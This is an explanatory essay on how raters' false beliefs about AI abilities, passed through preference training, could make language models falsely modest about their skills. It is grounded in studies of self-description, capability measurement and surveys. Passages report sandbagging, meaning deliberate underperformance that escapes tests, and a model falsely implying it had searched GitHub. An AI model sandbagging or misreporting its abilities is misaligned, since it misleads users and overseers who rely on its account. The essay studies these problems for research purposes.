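# How Raters' Mistaken Beliefs About AI Abilities Can Train Models into False Modesty

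## How models are trained to describe themselves

A large language model is a program that writes text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into assistants in several steps. In one step, people, or AI systems standing in for them, grade the model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the higher-graded ones. Some of these answers are self-descriptions, which are statements about what the model can do, knows or is. An assistant gives one when a user asks whether it can read a scanned contract or do long multiplication.

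Grades shape how a model describes itself, just as they shape the rest of its writing. A rater who wrongly believes that the model lacks some ability sees an accurate claim to that ability as boasting and a false denial as honesty. A model trained on enough grades based on this mistake might learn to understate what it can do. This false modesty would be unintentional, but it would mislead users deciding whether to give the model a task and safety researchers who rely on its account of its abilities.

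### From predicted text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

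A base model has no settled way of talking about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tracked self-descriptions through the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose makers published the training data and intermediate versions. The base model could continue a story in which a chatbot talks about itself, but only 1.8 percent of its continuations contained a first-person reference to being an AI.

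In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model practises the same next-token prediction on a small, hand-picked set of dialogues in which an assistant replies well. For OLMo 2, this set held about 0.65 billion tokens, against four trillion in pretraining, and it raised first-person AI references to 31.1 percent. The wording of the examples explains a good deal of the change. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a 383-billion-token text collection that predates the spread of chatbots, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection. Šekrst counted 2,664 occurrences per billion in the example answers. "I don't have access", which is closer to a statement about abilities, rose from about 100 per billion in Dolma to 729 in the example answers and 1,489 in the preference data used in the following stage, though this last count does not distinguish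 preferred answers from rejected ones. Šekrst was studying claims of consciousness rather than skill, but the counts suggest that a model can learn stock denials before anyone has graded its answers.

Next, a rater, human or AI, compares two answers to a prompt and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. Developers like comparisons because people find them much easier to give than demonstrations and a rater need not be good at the task, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each for raters to rank,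 and 31,000 more for the final stage, which needed no human labels.

Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in a preference pair is only the one the rater judged better than the other, and that both answers may be right or both wrong.

Training has become more elaborate since 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds, which mix preference data with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems do a large share of the grading, partly because they cost less than people. They sometimes grade against a rubric (a checklist written for the prompt at hand) or a written set of principles. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, occasionally above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. The share of preference data that comes from people is not public for the newest models.

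### What a grade does to the model

A pile of preference pairs cannot train a model until something turns it into a signal for answers that no rater has seen. In the standard method that something is a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then

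P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a rater chooses answer A is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95 percent if it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged, because only the differences matter.

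The formula includes the rater's choice but not whether the answer is true. If raters keep choosing a false answer, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer higher, and this does not count as an error in the fit.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy in this role, to produce answers with high reward. Without a constraint, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model is accurate only for answers roughly like those raters compared. Developers therefore add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy gives an answer much more often than the starting model did. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model but limits how much it can change to earn more reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety,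 since without it the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

When training combines the reward with the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. An answer that the starting model almost never gives will therefore stay rare unless its reward is very high, while one it already gives fairly often needs only a modest advantage in reward to become the usual reply. Stock denials are probably already fairly common in any model fine-tuned on examples like OLMo 2's, so the penalty would do little to limit them.

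Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a simpler way to optimize the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy can itself serve as the reward model, so developers can train it directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the opposite order from the label. The policy therefore also gets the larger correction when it ranks a pair correctly and the rater has mislabeled it.

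OLMo 2 also went through this stage. Šekrst found that DPO cut the share of affirmative answers to direct questions about consciousness from 25.2 to 12.4 percent and raised the share of denials from 44.0 to 61.2 percent. The example answers had supplied the vocabulary, and training on the preference pairs led the model to use it more regularly.

### Grading a sentence about an ability

Raters can check most answers in some way. They can compare a summary with the passage it summarises, or read a recipe for missing steps. But when a model describes one of its abilities, raters seldom see a test of that ability.

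Suppose a model multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time without a calculator or other tools. A user asks whether it can do this kind of multiplication, and a rater compares two answers. Answer A is that it usually can, but makes a mistake about one time in ten. Answer B is that language models cannot do arithmetic reliably. The rater believes B, perhaps because they saw an early chatbot get a sum wrong or read that these systems only predict words. They mark B as better in good faith, and the accurate answer enters the preference data as the rejected one.

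This rater chooses B because of a mistaken belief, not carelessness, so an instruction to reward honesty more strictly would make them more likely to choose B, because they think A overclaims. A quick trial might not help much either. In some grading tools the rater can chat with the model and give it a multiplication problem, but one correct answer would not show that the model is reliable, and one time in ten the answer would be wrong and seem to confirm the rater's belief. A fair check requires counting the correct answers across a batch of problems.

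Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters cannot give informative feedback when what they see leaves out the relevant part of the world. They cite an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen. Similarly, a rater who sees only a sentence about an ability cannot observe the ability itself.

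A model's claims about its abilities are easier to check than its claims about inner life. Šekrst observes, in discussing denials of consciousness, that no rater has access to a model's internal states. Nobody knows what test could replace that access. Testing whether a model can multiply is easy, but the usual comparison of two answers does not include such a test. The form on which InstructGPT's raters recorded details of each answer had twelve entries, including one for hallucination and one for expressing an opinion, but none specifically for claims about the model's own abilities. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure honesty as such because that would require comparing an answer with the model's "belief", which they had no way to infer. They instead measured whether the model's statements about the world were true.

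Developers can train a model to multiply without raters, because a program can check the answers and assign rewards automatically. But a rater with opinions about what language models can do may still judge what the model says about this skill. The model can then get better at multiplication while its description of the skill continues to reflect the raters' beliefs.

There is little evidence that models know their own abilities well enough to counteract raters' mistakes. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model entries how they would behave in nine evaluations and compared the predictions with measured behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, close to none. Seeing the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead did as well, at 0.28. Most of the evaluations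 concerned conduct, such as caving to pressure or breaking a policy, so the result applies only loosely to skills. Still, it suggests that what a model says about itself draws more on a general picture of AI assistants than on any private view of its own workings, and graded examples could shift that picture.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about rater misconceptions, meaning false beliefs that the model under grading lacks a capability it has, comes down to a chain:

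1. Raters hold such misconceptions.
2. The beliefs change their grades, so that an accurate self-description loses to a denial.
3. Many raters err in the same direction on the same kind of question, so the error survives when developers pool their grades.
4. Training turns the mistaken grades into a habit of the model, which then gives denials to questions that no rater ever saw.
5. The model's self-descriptions consequently fall below its measured abilities.

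The argument fails if any one link does. For example, a rater may think that models are bad at sums and still prefer answer A because it is specific and useful. The third premise is also open to a more general doubt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data the reverse. If that holds for self-descriptions, the third premise is weak for human raters and much stronger for AI raters. But the rule concerns preference data in general, and a widespread belief about computers is a likely exception. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions among the causes of bad labels, and warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but even high agreement would not be reassuring, because raters who share a false belief agree more often.

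The fifth premise doesn't necessarily follow from the fourth. A model that starts out overclaiming could become accurate under the same grades that would push an accurate model into false modesty. Other training data may also push in the opposite direction from these grades.

No known study tests the whole chain, from what raters believe about a model to what the model says about its abilities after training on their grades. Šekrst's trace bears on the fourth premise, but it concerns denials of consciousness, which cannot be checked against a measured truth. Blandfort and Pawar compared self-descriptions with measurements but did not vary the grades used in training. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *LADDER*, which examined how models assess their own abilities when feedback is incomplete or wrong. The models could accurately repeat performance figures they were given but struggled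 to form trustworthy assessments from experience. However, the feedback came through interaction, not from raters whose mistaken beliefs had entered the training data.

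## When a modest self-description is false

Whether "I can't do that" is true depends on how often the speaker would have to succeed to count as able. The model in the multiplication example gets 90 percent of four-digit products right. Its claim "I can't multiply four-digit numbers" is false if being able to multiply them means getting at least 80 percent right, but true if it means getting at least 99 percent right.

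Judging a claim about a capability requires knowing the task, the success rate that counts as being able to do it, and the conditions, including the prompt, any tools and the number of attempts. People leave most of this out in everyday speech.

### Task, success rate and conditions

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, distinguishes between claims that a model lacks a capability, has it partially or has it robustly. A bare "I can't" suggests that the model lacks the capability, which is wrong for the multiplying model, and a user who believes it has no reason to try giving the model a multiplication problem. The survey also describes a way to state a capability along with the inputs it holds for, so that a claim about four-digit numbers doesn't extend to all multiplication.

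No single success rate suits every purpose. Someone making a rough estimate might accept 80 percent, while an accountant would want more than 99. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, reports results at 50 and 80 percent success, but not at 99. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99 percent figure would require many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If a model solves 14 problems in a row, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 80 percent. To reach the same confidence for 99 percent, the model would have to solve 299 in a row.

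Reasoning settings can make an even larger difference. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 500 multiplication problems, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.8 percent exactly right at its highest reasoning setting, writing about 8,700 tokens per problem, and 14.2 percent at its lowest, writing 21. Kreitner and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds because they could not rule out hidden tool use by commercial models. Even so, "I can't multiply long numbers" was false for GPT-5 at the highest setting, though a fair description at the lowest.

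Extra attempts also raise the success rate. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will produce at least one correct answer in two tries 99 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. This helps only if the user can tell which answer is correct.

### Measuring the gap

With the task and conditions fixed, a subtraction gives the size of the error:

gap = measured success rate − claimed success rate

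A positive gap is false modesty and a negative gap is overclaiming, though neither term implies intent. "I can't" contains no number, but it amounts to a claim that the success rate is below whatever standard the listener has in mind. The results for the model that gets 90 percent of its products right are as follows.

| Self-description | Claimed success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "I get about 60 percent right" | 60% | +30 points: false modesty |
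| "I get about 90 percent right" | 90% | 0 |
| "I get 99 percent right" | 99% | −9 points: overclaiming |
| "I can't", with 80 percent as the standard | below 80% | more than +10 points: false modesty |
| "I can't", with 99 percent as the standard | below 99% | unknown, but the statement is true |

A small gap between the accuracy a model claims and its measured score is weak evidence that the claim is false. A score of 90 out of 100 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a claim of 86 percent would be consistent with it.

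How a test is marked can also create or hide a gap. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A marking program that rejects the correct answer 12,345,678 because of its commas is incomplete. It makes the model look worse at multiplication than it is, so a falsely modest description may seem accurate. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of addition in leading models, avoids this mistake by removing commas before marking. But it also accepts a response with several numbers if any of them is the right sum. Such lenient marking can raise the measured score and make an accurate description look too modest.

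Averages across different questions can mislead too. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to solve each question themselves or delegate it. Every model kept more questions than it could answer correctly. The paper points out that even matching totals would not have shown good self-knowledge, because a model could keep the right number of questions but the wrong ones. Similarly, suppose a model claims 60 percent at multiplication and scores 90, then claims 80 percent at translation and scores 50. The average gap between its claims and scores is zero, although it is wrong about both skills. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that models generally overclaim, but a model with that tendency could still be falsely modest about particular skills.

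### Caution and refusal

"I usually get these right, but check anything important" is a good description of the multiplying model. The advice to check reflects how serious a mistake could be and does not lower the claimed success rate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. If a calibrated model underestimates one skill, it will overestimate another. Repeatedly underestimating the same kind of skill suggests a bias.

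Sometimes a model says "I can't" when "I won't" would be more accurate. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, analysed a single 86-turn conversation in which a model readily assessed outside companies and fictional organisations. When asked about its own provider, it replied that the function was not available or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this "functional refusal". One conversation cannot show how common the pattern is or where it comes from, and Lee does not try to settle either question. Taken literally, these replies understate what the model can do. But the model gave them about its provider and not about other companies, whereas a rater's false belief that models cannot analyse companies should affect answers about every company.

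Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 blog post, deliberately varied the subject when asking Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, whether it could draw things in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). The question set morality aside and was only about whether the model was "physically" able to do it. Claude said it could draw a cat and drew one. It also said it could draw a mango and a person skiing. When asked about a bomb, it said it couldn't draw anything in ASCII or any other medium, and it gave similar answers about death, tear gas and a person bullying another person.

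The cat refutes the denial about the bomb, because that denial covered all ASCII art. In about three quarters of the pairs the author tried, the model said yes to the pleasant subject and denied being able to do the unpleasant one. It never did the reverse. The author suggests that the word "physically" may have made the model less certain of its abilities, so that the subject could influence its answer. The author makes no claim about how often Claude models do this, or why.

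A mistaken belief among raters that chatbots cannot draw explains this split poorly, because it should have made Claude as likely to deny that it could draw a cat as a bomb. A habit of refusing unpleasant requests fits better, but it explains one of the affirmative answers less well. When asked about drawing two friends, Claude said it could generate ASCII art, then added that it could not create images in any way and could only analyse existing ones. The subject was innocent, yet Claude still gave a stock denial, which contradicted its previous sentence.

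The post's next example also contains denials, but these are true. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access. When asked to search the code-sharing site GitHub for projects about "delicious fish", it produced a list, falsely implying that it had searched. When asked about "rotten fish", it correctly said it could not search GitHub directly. Counting denials alone as a sign of false modesty would have rated the overclaiming answer above the accurate one.

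### Sandbagging and claims nobody can check

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or denying an ability. When a model sandbags, the gap formula can fail to detect its false modesty. Suppose the multiplying model claims a 30 percent success rate and then gets 70 percent of the test wrong on purpose. Its measured success matches its claim, so the gap is zero. The formula detects false modesty only when the model makes a real attempt at the task.

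There is no basis for calling denials of experience modest, because they have no measured success rate to put into the formula. A small change in wording can make a self-description checkable. Nobody can currently check "I can't feel sadness", but "I can't recognise sadness in a message" is easy to check with a few hundred messages that people have labelled. Many stock denials combine both sorts of claim, as in "I'm just a program, so I don't understand emotions". A rater who grades the whole sentence may reward both a reasonable reluctance to claim feelings and a false statement about a skill.

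### Harder cases

Some abilities appear only when the user asks in the right way. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a capability by what a system can achieve within a given amount of work and input, and treats any change to the input that makes the task easier as assistance. By that definition, even an instruction to work step by step is assistance. But that instruction reveals nothing about the answer, whereas a prompt that supplies the partial products of a multiplication does part of the calculation. For someone who types a plain question, "I can't" is accurate if plain questions usually fail. A safety researcher who wants to know what a skilled user could get out of the model needs the score under the best available prompt, and by that measure "I can't" may be false. "Not reliably, unless you ask me to show each step" would serve both. Better prompts do not always exist. *AI-rithmetic* tried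 several on its addition problems and found none that significantly improved accuracy.

Tools raise a similar problem. In the same study, accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew longer for every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. That model would be right to say that it cannot reliably add very long numbers only when it cannot run code. It makes sense to judge such a statement against the system the user has, including its tools. A denial learned in training may easily become false later, because a developer can connect a tool to a finished model without changing what the model has learned to say about itself.

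A modest self-description can also be true of one model but false of its successor. *Won't vs. Can't* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predecessor denied that it could draw ASCII art, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Old denials may persist because a model's self-description seems to draw more on a general picture of AI systems than on knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own (0.24). If a model's picture of AI comes partly from text about weaker systems, it may claim limitations that those systems had but it does not.

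A model's statement that it lacks an ability may become false during training. Suppose the model gets 40 percent of multiplication problems right when raters compare its answers, and they correctly prefer the answer that says it cannot multiply reliably. Later, reinforcement learning with automatic checking raises its score to 90 percent, but nobody collects new grades on what it says about multiplication. The finished model is falsely modest, even though the raters were right about the model they graded. An investigator would need to know what the model could do when they graded it before blaming them for the false modesty.

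Correcting a model's self-description can change its behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar report that training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changes the behaviour. The rate used to check the new description therefore has to be measured after the correction.

### Why some underclaims cannot be refuted

Tests are better at exposing a model that exaggerates its abilities than one that hides them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this for a model's claims about whether it can tell two inputs apart, such as images of a 3 and an 8. If P(s) is what the model perceives when it receives input s, and E is the rule that turns what it perceives into a reply, then the reply is E(P(s)).

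Suppose the model cannot distinguish inputs s₁ and s₂ but claims that it can. Then P(s₁) = P(s₂), so it must give the same reply to both. If no reply is right for both, it gets at least one wrong, and anyone who can tell the inputs apart will catch the error by testing both. Guessing at random gives the model at most a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and if the tester shows each input five times, the chance of a perfect score falls below one in a thousand.

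Now suppose the model can distinguish the inputs but claims it cannot. It can apply an extra step, h, that discards the difference, so that h(P(s₁)) = h(P(s₂)), and base its reply on the result. For example, it might call both digits a 3. Its answers would be identical to those of a model that could not tell the digits apart, so no test of the answers alone could refute the claim.

The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which most tasks require but which isn't enough to do them. A program that copies its input gives a different output for every multiplication problem and solves none of them. Still, the asymmetry is familiar from ordinary testing. A model that can multiply can give wrong products on purpose, but one that can't multiply won't get hundreds right by luck.

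Mahran also shows only that such a disguise is possible. To imitate a particular weaker model exactly, the stronger one would have to predict and reproduce the weaker one's mistakes. An imperfect imitation would not necessarily expose the stronger model, since it might look like some other weak model. Altering the model is a more promising way to detect underperformance. In experiments by Tice and colleagues that Mahran discusses, adding random noise to the weights of models told to underperform raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise seems to have disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill.

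False modesty learned from mistaken grades would usually be much easier to expose. The raters reward the model for saying it can't do a task, but their grades don't require it to fail at the task too. A tester can ask the model whether it can multiply, then give it 500 problems and compare its claim with its results. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found an even plainer mismatch when it asked models for questions they might fail, along with the correct answers. Nearly all the models supplied factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The request forced them to name a weakness, so this is not evidence that they volunteer false denials, but it shows how easily one can be refuted.

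The tester should set the problems in a fresh conversation, because a model that has just denied an ability may act in keeping with the denial, and the test would then seem to confirm it. *Won't vs. Can't* describes an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer and had spent hours on tasks that included browsing Wikipedia. A new instance, asked to find photos of the author online, said that it could not access the internet. When asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it clicked on the text editor next to it. It had hit the right icon in nearly all the earlier sessions, though this one misplaced click may have been chance.

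## What raters believe models cannot do

The first premise is that raters hold false beliefs about what the model they are grading cannot do. Raters can't test a model on every ability it might claim, so they base most of their beliefs on other things, such as a few answers they have seen, experience with an older chatbot, an idea of how the technology works, or their grading rules. Any of these can lead a rater to overestimate or underestimate the model, but only underestimating it leads to false modesty.

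### Judging a model like a person

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call this process the human generalization function. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. Paid participants from the website Prolific made 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The survey did not name any model, so the judgements reflect beliefs about language models in general.

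Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged. To find the pairs that changed it, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict them from the text of the questions. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had changed them 81 percent of the time. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that they share to some extent.

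A model's mistakes are more likely than its successes to change people's beliefs about what it can do. BERT's estimate of the average chance of a change in belief was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. The difference is clearest with easy questions. People were unlikely to change their minds about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after it got a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to after it got the colour question wrong.

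Language models can fail at the basics and still handle advanced material, which people rarely do, so judging ability by basic mistakes works better for people than for models. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. METR gives a later example involving GPT-5 and tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Watching it fail repeatedly at one task would therefore reveal little about how it would do on another, even if both took an expert two hours.

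A rater who sees a model slip on an easy sum might wrongly conclude that it cannot multiply. But paying more attention to mistakes is not an error in itself, because a failure is more informative to someone who expected success. In all the mistaken inferences that Vafa and colleagues chose to display, people overestimated the model. They saw Llama-2 answer one question correctly and wrongly became more confident that it would answer a second correctly.

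The paper also scores how well people's beliefs fit each of eight models, giving credit for confidence when the model is right and for doubt when it is wrong. With equal weight on both, beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, at 0.569, though a person who always said "50 percent" would have scored 0.5. Vafa and colleagues then changed the weights to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure it is right, and GPT-4 dropped to last place. They conclude that large models can inspire false confidence. But this weighting penalizes trusting a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as doubting a right one, so underestimating a model hardly affects the score.

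The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and all the models are now old. Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they understood the models better, and recommended collecting new judgements over time.

### Beliefs that used to be true

A rater can also learn something true about language models and keep believing it after it becomes false. METR's time horizons give an idea of how quickly this can happen. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

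METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that leading models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two of the measurements in between.

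| Date | Model | 50 percent time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

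The later figures are rough, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and the November figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks. Still, a rater who decided in March 2025 that models usually fail at two-hour software tasks was right at the time, but that belief was out of date by August. A rater who extended the seven-month doubling time from March 2025 would also have underestimated later models, expecting a horizon of only about six hours in November 2026.

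Some of raters' beliefs about what models cannot do go out of date faster than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it climbs steadily for longer tasks. A model that can do two-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, and a modest improvement could overturn a rater's belief that it can manage only the former. Fithian describes going from three minutes to 30 as far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

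Specialists have trouble keeping up too. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but it is hard to say which forecast was better because the tasks changed. Raters, whose job is to grade answers rather than follow such measurements, are unlikely to do better.

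Some old beliefs about what models cannot do are still accurate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rater would be right to prefer "I'm not good at designing evaluations" to a confident claim, at least by METR's test.

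Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters who rely on benchmarks expect far too much. Naam compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply on METR's scale, at 80 percent success, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. The implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test with clear instructions and a checkable answer, and METR warns that agents do worse on messy tasks. So a rater could be right that a model would usually fail at a two-hour job in their office, but wrong to reject its claim that it usually succeeds at two-hour programming tests.

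### Theories about what a text predictor can do

Other misconceptions come from folk theories about how language models work. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses this term for the informal explanations people rely on to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. A well-known one is that language models are "just autocomplete". This is partly true, because base models learn by predicting the next token. According to Lin, the mistake is to confuse this training task with what the finished system can do, especially once a developer has connected it to tools.

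A rater can't tell how often a model will multiply correctly just from knowing that it was trained to predict text. GPT-5 predicts tokens at every reasoning setting, but it got nearly all its long multiplications right at the highest setting and few at the lowest. A rater who overlooks this could reason that such a model can produce only something that looks like a multiplication.

Raters can make a similar mistake about memory. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while people use it, so a well-informed rater may believe that it remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. But some products save information from earlier conversations and include it in the model's input. An assistant with this feature could truthfully say "I can use what you told me last week," and the rater would think the claim was false. Another of Lin's examples is the belief that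 models can only produce the average of the internet. It leads people to think bland writing is inevitable, when it depends partly on the prompt and on settings that control how varied the output is.

Educated raters may hold these theories too. Lin explains that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, and that researchers can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. Several of the slogans started as careful arguments by critics of the technology and became misleading when people repeated them as complete descriptions.

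Lin's paper classifies misconceptions but does not measure how many people hold them. For some of these misconceptions, the opposite belief is just as wrong. People may believe that a model remembers everything about them, or that it thinks like a human. A rater with either belief would be more likely to accept an exaggerated claim about the model's abilities than to reject an accurate one.

### Beliefs written into the rules

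Raters can also mark down a true claim because their instructions require it, even if they don't believe the claim is false. Lin found several of the misconceptions in academic publishers' AI policies as of April 2026. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) stated that AI systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has or lacks, when it is more useful to ask which tasks the system can do and how reliably. Both publishers also warned that some models have information only up to a certain date. Lin points out that this need not limit a system that can look up current information.

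SAGE and APS were not written for raters, but similar wording in a rating guideline would affect grades directly. Suppose a developer tells raters to mark down any answer in which the assistant claims to know about recent events. This is a good rule for a model without a search tool, which would have to make the information up. The developer later adds search and forgets to change the rule. "I can look up today's news" is now true, but raters who follow their instructions will prefer an answer that denies it, even though some of them may have seen the search tool work.

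Replacing these raters or teaching them more about AI would not solve the problem, because the mistake is in the rule. The mistake would also reach every rater on the project at once, which matters for the third premise. AI raters that follow a written rubric could make it too.

A written rule is at least easier to find and correct than a rater's belief. Lin recommends that any description of a model's capabilities specify the tools and settings involved. For example, "language models cannot look up recent events" would become "this version has no search tool", which the developer could check before each release. Leaving ability claims out of the guidelines keeps misconceptions out of them, but raters must then rely only on their own beliefs. InstructGPT's raters were in that position when they filled in a form with no entry for such claims.

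### Do people expect too little?

Surveys offer little support for the idea that people generally underestimate today's models. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the views of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff said in August 2026 when they thought AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 percent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

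Anthropic's staff build and use these models every day. If they are roughly right about what models can do now, so is the public, because the two groups agree. But both could be wrong, and the eight tasks were broad, so people could still be mistaken about particular skills. The analysis also left out the US adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 percent depending on the question. Some of them may become raters, and would then have to choose between two answers anyway.

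The groups differed more when they described their own work. Among US adults who use AI in their jobs, 26 percent told Sacher and colleagues that AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. The gap could mean that many people have not discovered what the models can do, or that Anthropic's staff have better tools or do work that suits AI better.

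In an earlier survey, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans in late 2025 how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks. For research, 75 percent rated it at least as good as people, but only 44 percent did for service and support. The other 56 percent includes people who skipped the question or did not know. The survey did not test any model on these tasks, so those who rated AI below people may have been right. Finding a misconception requires both a person's belief and a model's score on the same task. Vafa and colleagues had both, and they stressed overconfidence.

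The first premise could still be true despite this evidence, because it does not require raters to be pessimistic about AI in general. A person may trust a chatbot too much on medical questions and still wrongly believe that it cannot multiply. Such misconceptions are most likely where a skill has improved recently or where a popular theory implies that AI cannot have it. A survey about broad categories of work would probably miss them.

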